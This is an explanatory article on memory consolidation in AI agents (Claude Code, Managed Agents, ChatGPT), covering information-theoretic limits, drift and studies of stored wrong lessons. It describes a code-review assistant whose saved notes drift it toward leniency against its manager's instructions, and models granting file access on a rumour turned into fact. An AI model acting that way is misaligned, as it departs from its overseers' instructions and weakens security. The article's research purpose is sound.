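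Writing the result back to the same files overwrites the old notes, in a folder that the project's git history normally doesn't cover. The rewrite can also make dates misleading. Anthropic says that Claude Code records the time of writing in a memory file's header to show the user and Claude how current the fact is. If a background job rewrites a year-old note and the software stamps it in the usual way, the note will carry today's date although nobody has checked it against anything new.

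Claude Code is more cautious with instructions that people write. The command `/doctor prompt-audit` has Claude check CLAUDE.md and related files for contradictions, outdated advice and references to files that don't exist. Claude reports the problems it finds and proposes edits, but changes nothing until the user asks.

### ChatGPT's background memory

OpenAI also uses the word dreaming for the process behind ChatGPT's memory, and its *Dreaming* describes how the feature developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, which the model wrote during conversations, usually only on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, a background process that drew on past chats. It supplemented the list but was never good enough to replace it. The third version, which Thurrott dates to 4 June 2026, synthesises memory from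 many conversations without the user having to ask. OpenAI offered it first to paying users in the United States and planned to add free users in the following weeks, after cutting the computing needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

The new system also revises notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip ends. This prevents ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who is back in California. But the date alone doesn't show that the user went. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the revision replaces an accurate record of a plan with a false statement. "You planned to be in Singapore in July 2026" would be just as current, and the transcripts would support it.

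Users can inspect the result on a memory summary page. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can correct the summary by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and editing it. They can also delete items, or delete everything the summary shows and turn memory off. Some answers list their sources, such as a past chat or a connected email, which users can open or mark as irrelevant. OpenAI does not describe a step where users approve an update before it takes effect.

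These controls are incomplete. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. The list of sources may leave out some of what influenced an answer. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up, but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat and file that contains it, and disconnect any app that does. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that are still there.

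Some users prefer a list they control. On OpenAI's forum, Deltarune objected to the change in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, and a reply explained that the two serve different purposes. The help page calls the list "legacy" and lets users switch between the two systems where the option is available. According to another OpenAI help page, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change. OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember.

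| | Dreaming in Managed Agents | Auto-dream in Claude Code | Dreaming in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the job reads | One memory store and 1–100 sessions that the developer selects | The memory files and past transcripts | Past chats; ChatGPT's memory can also draw on saved memories, files and connected apps |
| Does it re-read transcripts? | Yes | Yes, if Claude Code has not yet deleted them | It draws on chat history; OpenAI doesn't say how much it re-reads |
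| Does the old version survive? | Yes, the original store stays intact | Only if the user has a copy | OpenAI describes no earlier versions of the summary; some plans have version history for saved memories |
| What the user sees before the change | The finished new store, if the developer chooses to review it | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the user sees afterwards | Both stores and a transcript of the dream | The rewritten files and an entry in the task list | A partial summary and, under some answers, a list of sources |

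The entries for auto-dream rest on *How Claude Dreams* and may not match what every user has.

### What many transcripts reveal

A wrap-up routine couldn't tell whether the slow connection was rare when the upload test failed on a train. A job that reads three months of transcripts might find forty office sessions in which the test passed within 5 seconds and two train journeys on which it didn't. It could then restore the missing condition to the note "Always use the longer timeout". It could also detect that the developer has corrected the same small formatting error in six sessions, even if no single correction seemed worth saving.

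According to Anthropic, a single agent can't see patterns such as recurring mistakes, workflows that several agents arrive at separately, and preferences that a team shares. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, uses dreaming to carry over workarounds for particular file types. A job with all the agents' transcripts can detect that several of them had the same problem with a file type, even if each agent met it only once and couldn't tell that others had too.

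Contradictions are easier to resolve too, because dated transcripts show which statement came later. If one note lists releases on Fridays and another on Thursdays, the job can look up when the team moved them. But the later statement may be an exception, such as a Thursday release scheduled because that Friday was a holiday. A job that reads the conversation closely can catch this, while one that compares only the two notes will probably replace the usual Friday schedule with the exception.

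More transcripts also don't always provide more evidence, because saved notes affect later sessions. If the wrap-up saved the timeout rule on the day of the train journey, three months of transcripts would repeatedly show the long timeout and a passing test, unless the test also recorded how long each upload took. Agents that share a store can adopt the same workflow because they all read the same note. A job that looks for recurring patterns could count this as independent agreement.

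The choice of sessions matters for the same reason. A busy service may produce thousands of sessions a week, but one dream can read at most 100. If a developer selects only failures, Claude will see many examples of a habit going wrong and none of it working. Claude may then write a warning against a habit that usually helps.

### How far a bad edit spreads

A wrap-up note usually stays within one project, but a consolidated store can reach every agent the developer's software attaches it to. Suppose an agent at a law firm notes that one client sends scanned contracts that need a special conversion step. If a dream merges that note with others about contracts and drops the client's name, every agent that drafts contracts may start converting files that were fine. One lawyer's preference for a heading style can likewise become the default across the firm.

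Deletions also spread, and they are harder to notice than wrong instructions because they leave no line for someone to find. An agent that has lost a warning repeats the old mistake. The developer of a Managed Agent can compare the new store with the original and restore the missing line, but a ChatGPT user has only the current summary, which may never have shown the detail.

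## Formal accounts of why repeated rewriting loses information

A consolidation job can rewrite a note from the existing note alone, or it can go back to the transcript the note was based on. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, gives a reason to prefer the transcript. The argument holds however good the model is, but it can't be used to predict how fast notes lose information.

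### A chain of copies

Suppose the first note about the upload test had correctly included the cause: "On the train's slow connection, the upload test needs 30 seconds." A tidying job shortens it to "The upload test needs 30 seconds." Months later, another job rewrites the note from that shorter version alone. The model might correctly guess that a slow network was to blame, but the guess is no evidence of the real cause, because the model would have made the same guess from the same text if the server had been overloaded instead.

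The general result is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the original event and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on the successive versions of the note. If the writer of each version has no information about X except what the previous version contains, then

> I(X; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Mₙ)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which the note reduces a reader's uncertainty about the event. The inequality proves that a later version can't recover information an earlier one lost. It doesn't prove that every rewrite loses information, since a verbatim copy keeps all of it. A better model may lose less at each step, but it can't restore the train from a note that doesn't mention it.

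*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies the same inequality to writing a single note, replacing the event with the answer to some future question. A compressed note can't contain more information about that answer than the full history did. According to the paper, this matters especially for memory because later questions often depend on details that look minor when the system writes the note, such as exact values, units, negations and rejected options.

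Re-reading the transcript breaks the chain, because the writer then has a source of information about X besides the old note, and the new version can be more informative than the one it replaces. A later session can have the same effect if the developer mentions the train again. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with chains of agents that passed on notes of at most 300 characters about games with hidden rules. The chains learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. When each writer could read the full record of earlier games, the chains recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest.

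This escape closes when Claude Code deletes the transcript, unless the same facts are available elsewhere.

### A model of damage and repair

A small model gives a feel for how losses add up. It is only an illustration, and the rates in it are invented. Count every note as either sound or damaged. At each rewrite, a share p of the sound notes becomes damaged and a share r of the damaged notes becomes sound again. If s is the share of sound notes, then

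> sₙ₊₁ = (1 − p) × sₙ + r × (1 − sₙ)

Suppose all notes are sound at first and p is 0.02, so each rewrite damages one in fifty of the notes that are still sound. A nightly job reaches 50 rewrites in about seven weeks.

| Share of damaged notes repaired at each rewrite (r) | Sound after 10 rewrites | Sound after 50 rewrites | Sound in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 83% | 56% | 50% |
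| 0.10 | 88% | 83% | 83% |

With no repair, the share of sound notes after n rewrites is 0.98 to the power n, which falls toward zero. With any repair, the share settles at r/(p + r), where each rewrite repairs as many notes as it damages. This level depends on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the damage rate to 0.01 or doubling the repair rate to 0.20 would raise it from 83% to 91%. The store reaches the same level in the long run wherever it starts, even if every note is damaged at first.

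After 10 rewrites, the three stores are only 6 percentage points apart, so a short trial could easily miss a difference that becomes very large by the fiftieth rewrite.

The data-processing inequality limits where repairs can come from. A job that reads only the notes can sometimes restore a lost condition from a duplicate elsewhere in the store. If there is no duplicate, the job needs a transcript, a test result or a person who remembers the condition. A job with access to none of these probably has an r close to zero.

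The model treats the damage rate p as fixed, although bad notes can lead to more bad notes through the sessions they influence. If every 10% of the store that is damaged adds one percentage point to p, and r is 0.10, the share of sound notes settles at 64% instead of 83%.

It also gives every note the same weight, though a store can be 83% sound and still have lost its most important line. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that important details that rarely come up tend to vanish by the third round of compression. It gives the example of an instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly". The survey says this kind of loss matches problems reported with deployed chatbots and coding assistants, but the third round is an example, not a measured average.

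### Choosing what to lose

Losing information isn't always harmful. Notes have to be short, so the practical question is what to leave out.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) treats agent memory as a problem in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression when some loss is acceptable. The rate is the size of the compressed memory the agent can use. The distortion is the harm the compression does, defined as the expected error on later tasks. The best memory is the one with the lowest distortion among those that fit within a size budget B.

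They derive a lower bound on the error from two standard results, the data-processing inequality and Fano's inequality. In words, it is

> chance of a wrong answer ≥ (bits needed − bits kept − 1) / bits needed

when all possible answers are equally likely and the full history would settle which is right. Suppose a user will ask for an order number that could be any of 1,024 values, which takes 10 bits to specify. If the notes keep 4 of those bits, the chance of error is at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%. The true figure is far worse. Four bits narrow the field to 64 candidates, and a guess among them is wrong 98% of the time. The bound guarantees that errors occur, whatever form the memory takes, but it doesn't estimate how many.

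A wrap-up routine has to write its notes before it knows what the user will ask, so it must spread the available space over everything that might come up. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra memory this requires at the entropy of the question, which is the number of bits needed to specify which question the user will ask. That looks too low. Suppose the store should cover eight unrelated settings of 10 bits each, and the next question is equally likely to be about any of them. Specifying the question takes 3 bits, so by their rule 13 bits written in advance should do as well as 10 bits written with the question known. But 13 bits can hold only one setting and part of another. Notes that can answer any of the eight questions need all 80 bits.

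Their main practical conclusion, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that a system that can retrieve what it left out will do better than one that can't on exactly the questions that need the missing detail. They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model read a long document in pieces and was later asked for twelve facts from it. When it repeatedly overwrote its memory with a summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. When it could search an archive of the original pieces, it recalled about 95%. The archive held the whole document, so it took up more disk space than the summary, but disk space is cheap and the context window is scarcer.

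*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives a second rate-distortion account, in which merging notes does no harm if a single action would be nearly the best choice in every situation the merged note covers. Notes about slow uploads on a train and in a hotel can share one line because the longer timeout suits both. A note about the office has to stay separate, even if its wording is similar, because the longer timeout doesn't suit the office.

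Checking notes two at a time isn't enough to show that they can all be merged safely. Suppose an assistant records when three clients can take a weekly call. The first can do Monday or Tuesday, the second Tuesday or Wednesday, and the third Monday or Wednesday. Any two of them share a day, but no day suits all three, so a job that approves merges after comparing pairs could produce a single entry that is wrong for at least one client. The paper also proves that finding the best way to divide up a large set of histories is NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly in every case.

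Besides its proofs, the paper reports measurements on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Similarity of description only very weakly predicted whether two pieces of evidence belonged together, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Retrieval by description found 66% of the evidence needed to answer, against 83% for the paper's own method under the same budget. These results support choosing memories by their effect on decisions. But the paper's method sorts histories after the question is given, so the results don't show that an overnight job could choose equally well without the question.

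### Edits that reach other tasks

An update can improve the notes for one task and still make the agent worse at another. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, calls this interference and defines it as the expected difference between the agent's policy before and after an update. The policy is how likely the agent is to take each possible action for a given query.

Inhar argues that interference depends on the overlap between the notes an update changes and the notes that other queries retrieve. If a query retrieves only unchanged notes, the model receives the same input as before and behaves as it did before. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means completely different behaviour, this gives

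> average change ≤ share of queries that retrieve an edited note

If a job rewrites one topic file that 5% of queries retrieve, the average change can't exceed 0.05. But Claude Code loads the start of MEMORY.md in every session, so the share there is 100% and the bound no longer limits the change. This supports keeping memory in separate modules and editing the always-loaded part with the most care.

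The bound requires what Inhar calls routing stability, meaning that the update must not change which notes each query retrieves. Consolidation often breaks this condition. If a job merges the file on testing with the file on deployment, every deployment query also retrieves text about tests. Changing an index entry can likewise send an agent to a different file, even when the files themselves haven't changed.

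A low interference score isn't always good either, because interference measures any change in behaviour, whether or not the change is harmful. If the team moves its releases from Friday to Thursday, a correct update should change the agent's behaviour on every task that involves a release. A store that kept these tasks separate would score well but leave some of them with the wrong day.

Inhar presents this as a position supported by a formal result, not as an experimental finding. Others have measured related effects. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a store consolidated across 15 tasks ended up performing much worse than notes made freshly for each task, and it collected overgeneralised entries about five times as fast. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent adopts valid updates, keeps established facts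 and resists misleading memories. Its results show that related notes can still lead an agent to the wrong decision after it has retrieved the right note, so separate files help only if the search keeps the distracting notes out.

### Semantic, procedural and goal drift

The accounts above describe damage as missing information or changed behaviour. Lam and colleagues instead divide drift into three forms, according to what goes wrong.

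Semantic drift is a gradual change in the meaning of stored facts as the system repeatedly summarises them. In one example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". The note becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the assistant ends up suggesting wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. The data-processing inequality would lead us to expect the loss of "mild", but it doesn't explain where "very" came from. Liu cites a theory of chains of learners that may explain it. When each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts toward what the learners already expected. If a model's training has made enthusiasm for hot food more familiar than a liking for mild spice, repeated rewriting could pull the note in that direction.

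Procedural drift affects the agent's methods. An agent might find a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program, save it as the standard procedure, and never look for the direct route. This can happen without any rewriting, and copying the note word for word would preserve the problem. Comparing the note with the transcript wouldn't expose the problem either, since the note may accurately describe what worked.

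In goal drift, an agent's behaviour moves away from its original instructions because biases have built up in its memory. For example, a manager might set up an assistant to review code strictly. Over several months, the assistant saves notes that one developer likes short reviews, that another was annoyed by comments on style, and that a third needed a quick approval before a deadline. Each note may be true, but together they can make the assistant lenient. Someone has to compare the assistant's behaviour with the manager's instructions to find this kind of drift.

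Lam and colleagues treat outdated facts, such as the old note about Friday releases, as a separate problem, because an outdated note may still match its transcript exactly.

They propose a formula for semantic drift only. A program converts the notes and a reference text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates

> drift = 1 − similarity(notes, reference)

The ideal reference would be the truth, but the suggested practical substitute is an unalterable log of what the agent observed. Using embeddings to compare the memory with this log takes little compute, but it may miss the errors that matter most. For example, "Call the production database directly" and "never call the production database directly" are opposite instructions that share nearly all their words, and embeddings often place such sentences close together.

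Lam and colleagues also prove that if each update adds at most ε of drift, T updates add at most T × ε. If the system corrects its notes against the log every N updates, drift stays below about N × ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. For a nightly job with a weekly correction, the limit after a year would be about 7ε instead of 365ε. The proof is short because it assumes the difficult part, which is that the correction works and leaves only a small error however long the system has been running. Both figures are upper limits, and uncorrected notes may drift less because some updates may do no damage or may undo earlier mistakes.

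The paper reports no experiment but lists hypotheses for others to test, including that drift grows roughly in a straight line without correction and levels off with it. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that when summaries are repeatedly rewritten without an archive, errors grow faster than the number of rewrites because stored mistakes distort later rewrites. In their own small test, recall was lowest when the model summarised most often, but the model lost about half the facts at every frequency, so the result is not clear evidence of acceleration. In the damage-and-repair model, losses are fastest at the start and slow down as fewer sound notes remain to be damaged.

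## Tracing studies of wrong lessons that are stored and reused

Average scores can show that an agent gets worse as it rewrites its notes, but not which note did the damage. Some researchers have therefore followed single errors, from the session in which an agent drew a wrong conclusion to later sessions in which it acted on the saved version. The path usually looks like this:

> wrong inference → stored rule → altered behaviour → new transcript that seems to confirm the rule

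In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every hour the software cleared the context window and reset the island, but the agents kept their memory files. One agent had recorded as fact that the island's rock could not be placed. The note gave the agent little reason to test this, but it eventually tried again at a greater height, and the rock stayed in place.

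Cloos and colleagues also tested the effects of editing memory files. Deleting a false belief that an agent had acquired on the island improved its performance, while deleting the description of a useful technique worsened performance on the task that required it. This is good evidence that the notes caused the differences, because only the note had changed in each case.

An edit like this requires knowing which note to delete, and in a large store nobody may know. *MemTrace* (2026) presents a tool that logs memory operations as a graph and traces a failed answer back to the faulty step. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) instead compares runs with and without a memory from the same starting state. Some runs include the memory only at the first step, some at every step and some only from the third step onward. These comparisons separately test whether a memory changes the agent's action, whether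 the change carries forward and whether the agent recovers.

### Failures that the agent misdiagnosed

Reflexion, the 2023 system in which a model writes lessons from its own failures, relies on the model to work out what went wrong. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) tested whether the model could do this, using old Reflexion logs of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, playing a text-based household game called ALFWorld. After each failure, the game reset and gave the agent the same task again, so whenever the agent had a wrong account of the task, it also had the correct one.

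To find notes that had stopped changing, they defined the Reflection Repetition Rate, or RRR:

> RRR = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

A reflection counts as a near copy of an earlier one if a string-comparison program scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies of earlier ones, the RRR is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call an environment (one game layout with its task) "frozen" when its RRR is at least 0.5.

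Of the 50 environments in which the agent wrote a reflection, 16 were frozen. The frozen environments took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, and RRR correlated strongly with the number of attempts (0.81). Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection cannot repeat itself.

The 16 frozen environments produced 121 reflections, and none named the object the task was about. In one environment, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, meaning that the agent stores a false account and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence. Their test is crude because it would count "I should have opened the fridge first" as confabulated, even if it were true, for not naming the mug.

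They then replaced part of the self-diagnosis with a program that searched each transcript for actions the agent had repeated in a loop and actions where the game's response was "Nothing happens." The model received a list of these actions along with the task, and had to explain those failures without inventing its own interpretation.

| | Original reflections | With failures extracted by program |
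|---|---|---|
| Reflections that name the correct object | 0 of 121 (0%) | 134 of 156 (86%) |
| Average RRR | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The fall in repetition is more informative than the rise in correct mentions, because the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name exact objects. Some of that rise would have happened whatever the program found. The agent solved 3 of the 16 environments with this feedback and 2 with no memory. In the extra environment, the agent had been following a search plan from a different room layout until the list of failed actions led it to look for another lamp.

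How much harm the original notes did is less clear. When Dixit and colleagues wiped the memory before every attempt, the agent solved two environments on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts, which the paper attributes to the model's limited ability. But in the paper's table, the original runs took between 2 and 14 attempts to reach a solution, and no more than 9 in ten of those 14 environments. If the table is right, the agent solved some tasks with the bad notes that it couldn't solve in as many attempts without them.

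That also casts some doubt on the zero, because an agent that kept writing about the wrong object would be unlikely to finish the right task after five or six attempts. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from folder names, and a mismatch between folders and logs would also produce a zero. I would put more weight on the two environments where wiping the memory helped, though that is only two cases.

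A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the same environments. It still solved only two of the environments, and its average RRR was 0.53, so reading the task better didn't stop it from repeating itself.

The type of feedback may matter too. Frozen memory affected 32% of household environments and 82% of online shopping tasks. In both domains, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In programming, where a test shows which check failed, frozen memory affected 17% of problems. More than half of the reflections in frozen shopping cases only restated the symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, and didn't identify which size, colour or price limit the agent had missed. However, the domains differ in many other ways, and a direct trial on four frozen programming problems gave no clear support. The agent solved two of the four before it received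 the failing check and two after. It solved the one new success on its first attempt, before writing any reflection, and repetition rose on the two problems where it wrote reflections.

Agents can also keep a false note even when they can see evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) follows individual claims through successive memory updates. In one episode, the memory listed a pot as holding an unknown substance, and this claim remained through several updates even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The agent's location in the same memory was wrong, then corrected, and later wrong again. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. On a new problem, the agent recognised that the answer was 61, then doubled it and gave 122.

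### Imitating earlier work

Errors can also be stored in records of past tasks, not just in written lessons. In an earlier study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had agents save finished tasks and their outputs, then retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next task. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake and may then save the new output as another example.

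The study tested four rules for what to save, with three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned short driving paths, and one classified attacks on networked devices.

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond 100–180 starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
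| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything gave the worst results for all three agents, though the differences were small for the network agent. Letting the model judge what to save helped the health records agent a lot, but the driving agent did worse with it than when it saved nothing new.

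To measure the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples but with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. The agent using its own outputs did worse from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent had saved everything or relied on the model's judgement, and closed when the saved outputs had passed the check. Both versions used the same examples, so the number of memories can't explain the difference.

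A weak judging model also did harm when it chose which records to delete. The network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when that model removed records that had seemed unhelpful, but rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when deletions were based on the check against correct answers.

Later work supports the finding that stored errors spread, but how they spread varies. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) measured how much of an error inserted into a conversation persisted through the memory and how much through the questions that followed. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrong preferences lasted longest, mainly because they stayed in memory. With another, OLMo3-7B-Instruct, wrong plans lasted longest, and they also changed what came up next in the conversation. In that case, correcting the stored note might not be enough, because the false plan has already affected the conversation.

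*Experience Rot* (2026) notes that studies of this type vary the agent's experience and keep the environment fixed. It instead keeps the experience fixed and changes the environment, to test whether agents check for changes before they reuse what worked. A record can pass every check when it is saved and still mislead the agent after the environment changes. The paper also cites a finding that detailed transcripts can hinder adaptation to new tasks, while abstract procedures transfer more reliably. This is a reason to write lessons down.

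### Wrong rules that produce more wrong rules

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish an error in a stored transcript from an error in a rule that a model has inferred. An agent may copy a mistake from a transcript when it retrieves that transcript for a similar task. A faulty rule can shape the agent's actions in many tasks, and a model that later summarises those tasks may infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Deleting the original rule does not remove the transcripts it influenced or any newer versions of the rule.

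An alternative called Anti-Persistence saves transcripts and outcomes but no rules. For each task, the software retrieves similar past attempts. It then either passes them on directly or has a model extract patterns from successes, draft a strategy, or write warnings based on failures, depending on which option has worked on similar tasks. After the task, the software discards the guidance and keeps the new transcript.

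Wang and colleagues tested the design on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments, with three open-weight models. Each system learned from ten rounds of 50 training tasks, with separate tasks for the tests. Average success over the nine combinations was:

| What the agent kept | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Transcripts only | 53.5% |
| Inferred rules only | 49.0% |
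| Transcripts and rules | 49.3% |
| Transcripts, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Agents that stored rules did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations, so "worse" in the title means worse than other kinds of memory. On average, agents that kept only transcripts did better than agents that kept both transcripts and rules.

The full design also includes the software that chooses how to use old attempts, which could explain some of its lead. A closer comparison kept the temporary guidance in both versions and changed only whether the system saved it. Saving it cut success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. On shopping tasks, the two models lost 12 and 7 percentage points, respectively.

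A separate trial measured the direct effect of rules that the researchers knew to be wrong. On 30 tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules (about five more tasks) and 20% with incorrect ones (about one fewer). The trial was small and tested only a single use of the rules, so it can't show what happens when an agent saves the results and learns from them again.

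The evidence for that full loop, in which harmful rules lead to more harmful rules, is weaker than the performance results. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from transcripts that had involved a flagged rule. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. Task difficulty could explain this without any inherited error, because a rule that agents retrieve mainly for hard tasks will look harmful. Wang and colleagues present the result only as an association, and they had not rechecked the totals against the detailed logs.

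Under their design, a model could also relearn a discarded lesson from the transcript. Suppose the assistant on the train had discarded "Always use the longer timeout" at the end of the session. The transcript would still show it raising the limit to 30 seconds and the test passing, and a model that read the transcript the next week could easily infer the same rule.

### Breaking the chain from outside

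The easiest safeguard is to ask the model to check its own lesson, but in several studies reviewed in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models did not reliably correct their reasoning without external feedback. The paper's own explanation is that a request to revise supplies no new information, so the model in effect generates another answer.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) adds that models can often spot the error. Researchers gave nine models the same wrong claim, labelled either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly rejected the claim much more often when the label gave an outside source. Their final answers were no more accurate, though, because they often reached the right answer without mentioning the error when the claim was labelled as their own thought. That may be good enough for the task, but an end-of-session routine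 would then read a transcript in which nothing marks the claim as wrong.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, measured how often an agent turns its own mistake into advice. In their example, an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for changes to a booking. An agent tries one, gets a refusal, concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and saves advice to reorder them and try again. Human annotators labelled the lessons that four methods had saved from a set of retail tasks, all with at least one failed attempt:

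| Who wrote and checked the lessons | Lessons that endorsed the error |
|---|---|
| The model that did the task | 22% |
| A model that first judged whether the attempt had succeeded | 16% |
| One model comparing four of its own attempts | 11% |
| A separate model comparing attempts by two others, which then voted | 5% |

In the last method, both voting models had to approve each lesson. They received the attempts, the rules and the tools' responses, but not the correct answers. In a separate test on a fixed set of proposed lessons, this vote rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and 18% of the correct ones. On selected new tasks, removing or correcting a bad lesson made the agent less likely to repeat the error.

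Even so, the model that wrote lessons on its own scored 82.9% on the retail tasks, slightly above its 82.2% without memory. A store in which a fifth of the lessons are wrong can still help somewhat, at least when the agent repeats the tasks it learned from, as it did here.

Lessons can also last when they follow a successful repair. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) examines mistakes that an agent had already fixed once. With a saved lesson, 76.9% of the repairs still worked at the second encounter and 67.3% at the third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for an agent that had simply retried. These lessons had an advantage over Reflexion's because they started from an attempt that worked, while Reflexion's were guesses about failed attempts.

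An outside signal can stop a wrong lesson at several points. An error message can correct the diagnosis before the model writes a rule, and a check against a known answer can keep a bad record out of the store. Once a wrong rule is stored, someone or something has to try the action it forbids, as the agent on the island did with the rock.

But a test result can correct a rule only if the rule could fail the test. With the limit at 30 seconds, the upload test would pass both on the train and in the office, so a pass can't count against the rule. Restoring the 5-second limit on the office network would be more informative, because if the upload still passes, the word "always" is wrong.

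### What to ask at the end of a session

An end-of-session prompt that asks the model what it learned calls for the same open-ended diagnosis as Reflexion did. It would be safer to start with facts that a program can copy from the transcript: the command that failed, the exact error, what changed and the result of the next run. The model can then propose a rule to store with those facts. Dixit and colleagues tried a simpler version, a template that made the model quote the failed step before giving a cause and a new plan. With this template, the agent solved the same two environments as it had without memory, so the template seems to have prevented the harm in those cases without adding new ability.

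The template should also have a field for what the agent didn't try. In the train example, the note might read, "The upload test failed at 5 seconds on a slow connection and passed at 30. I didn't try 5 seconds on the office network." An agent in a later session could act on that note and see which test could overturn it, whereas "Always use the longer timeout" would give the agent no reason to run that test.

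Some sessions produce no test result, for example when a user and an assistant plan a project or edit a report. Any correction from the user is then the main outside signal, and the routine should save it in the user's own words. If the user corrected nothing, the model can record what it did and wait to write a general rule until a later session provides evidence for it.

A second model can help with the sorting, but a rule it approves may still not be worth keeping. In a shopping trial by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before the agent saved it, and the success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. When they gave the approved rules to the agent that already used transcripts and temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

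## Tests of how stored notes gain certainty and authority

A note can go wrong even when nobody has misdiagnosed anything. The model may keep what a person said but drop who said it, how sure they were or how long it was meant to apply. Suppose a colleague tells an assistant during a busy week:

> Priya thinks we can skip the security review until Friday.

A consolidation job might store this as:

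> The team skips the security review.

An assistant with either version could probably answer a benchmark question about what the team was doing about the review that week. But to decide next Monday whether to release unreviewed code, it needs the missing details: Priya may have had no power to waive the review, she wasn't certain, and the exception has expired. Researchers who want to detect this loss of provenance therefore have to test what agents do with the notes as well as what they recall.

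### From a passing remark to a record

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested Mem0 and LangChain's LangMem, two products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations. In one case, a user complained that the coffee machine had broken again and added that "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week." In the scenario, Alice had only viewer access, the lowest level.

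Both products turned all five versions of this remark into a plain statement about Alice, dropping the speaker and the casual setting. A control store that saved each message word for word, with its speaker, did not. Kwon describes this as the loss of a hedge, but the five remarks contained no "maybe" or "I think".

A smaller test of Zep, a service that stores memories as a graph of facts, gives better evidence that hedges disappear. Given a rumour that someone had been promoted, Zep recorded the promotion as fact in 11 of 12 cases, but it never did this with "probably an admin". Zep also kept the original messages, so a person could still check them.

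To find out which losses affect decisions, Kwon put the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. Each model controlled access to files and could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if Alice's clearance was unclear.

| Wording of the note | Requests wrongly granted, by model |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% for all five |
| The same, attributed to a user | 79–81% for four, 47% for one |
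| The same, falsely attributed to an official record | 81% for all five |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% for four, 40% for one |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

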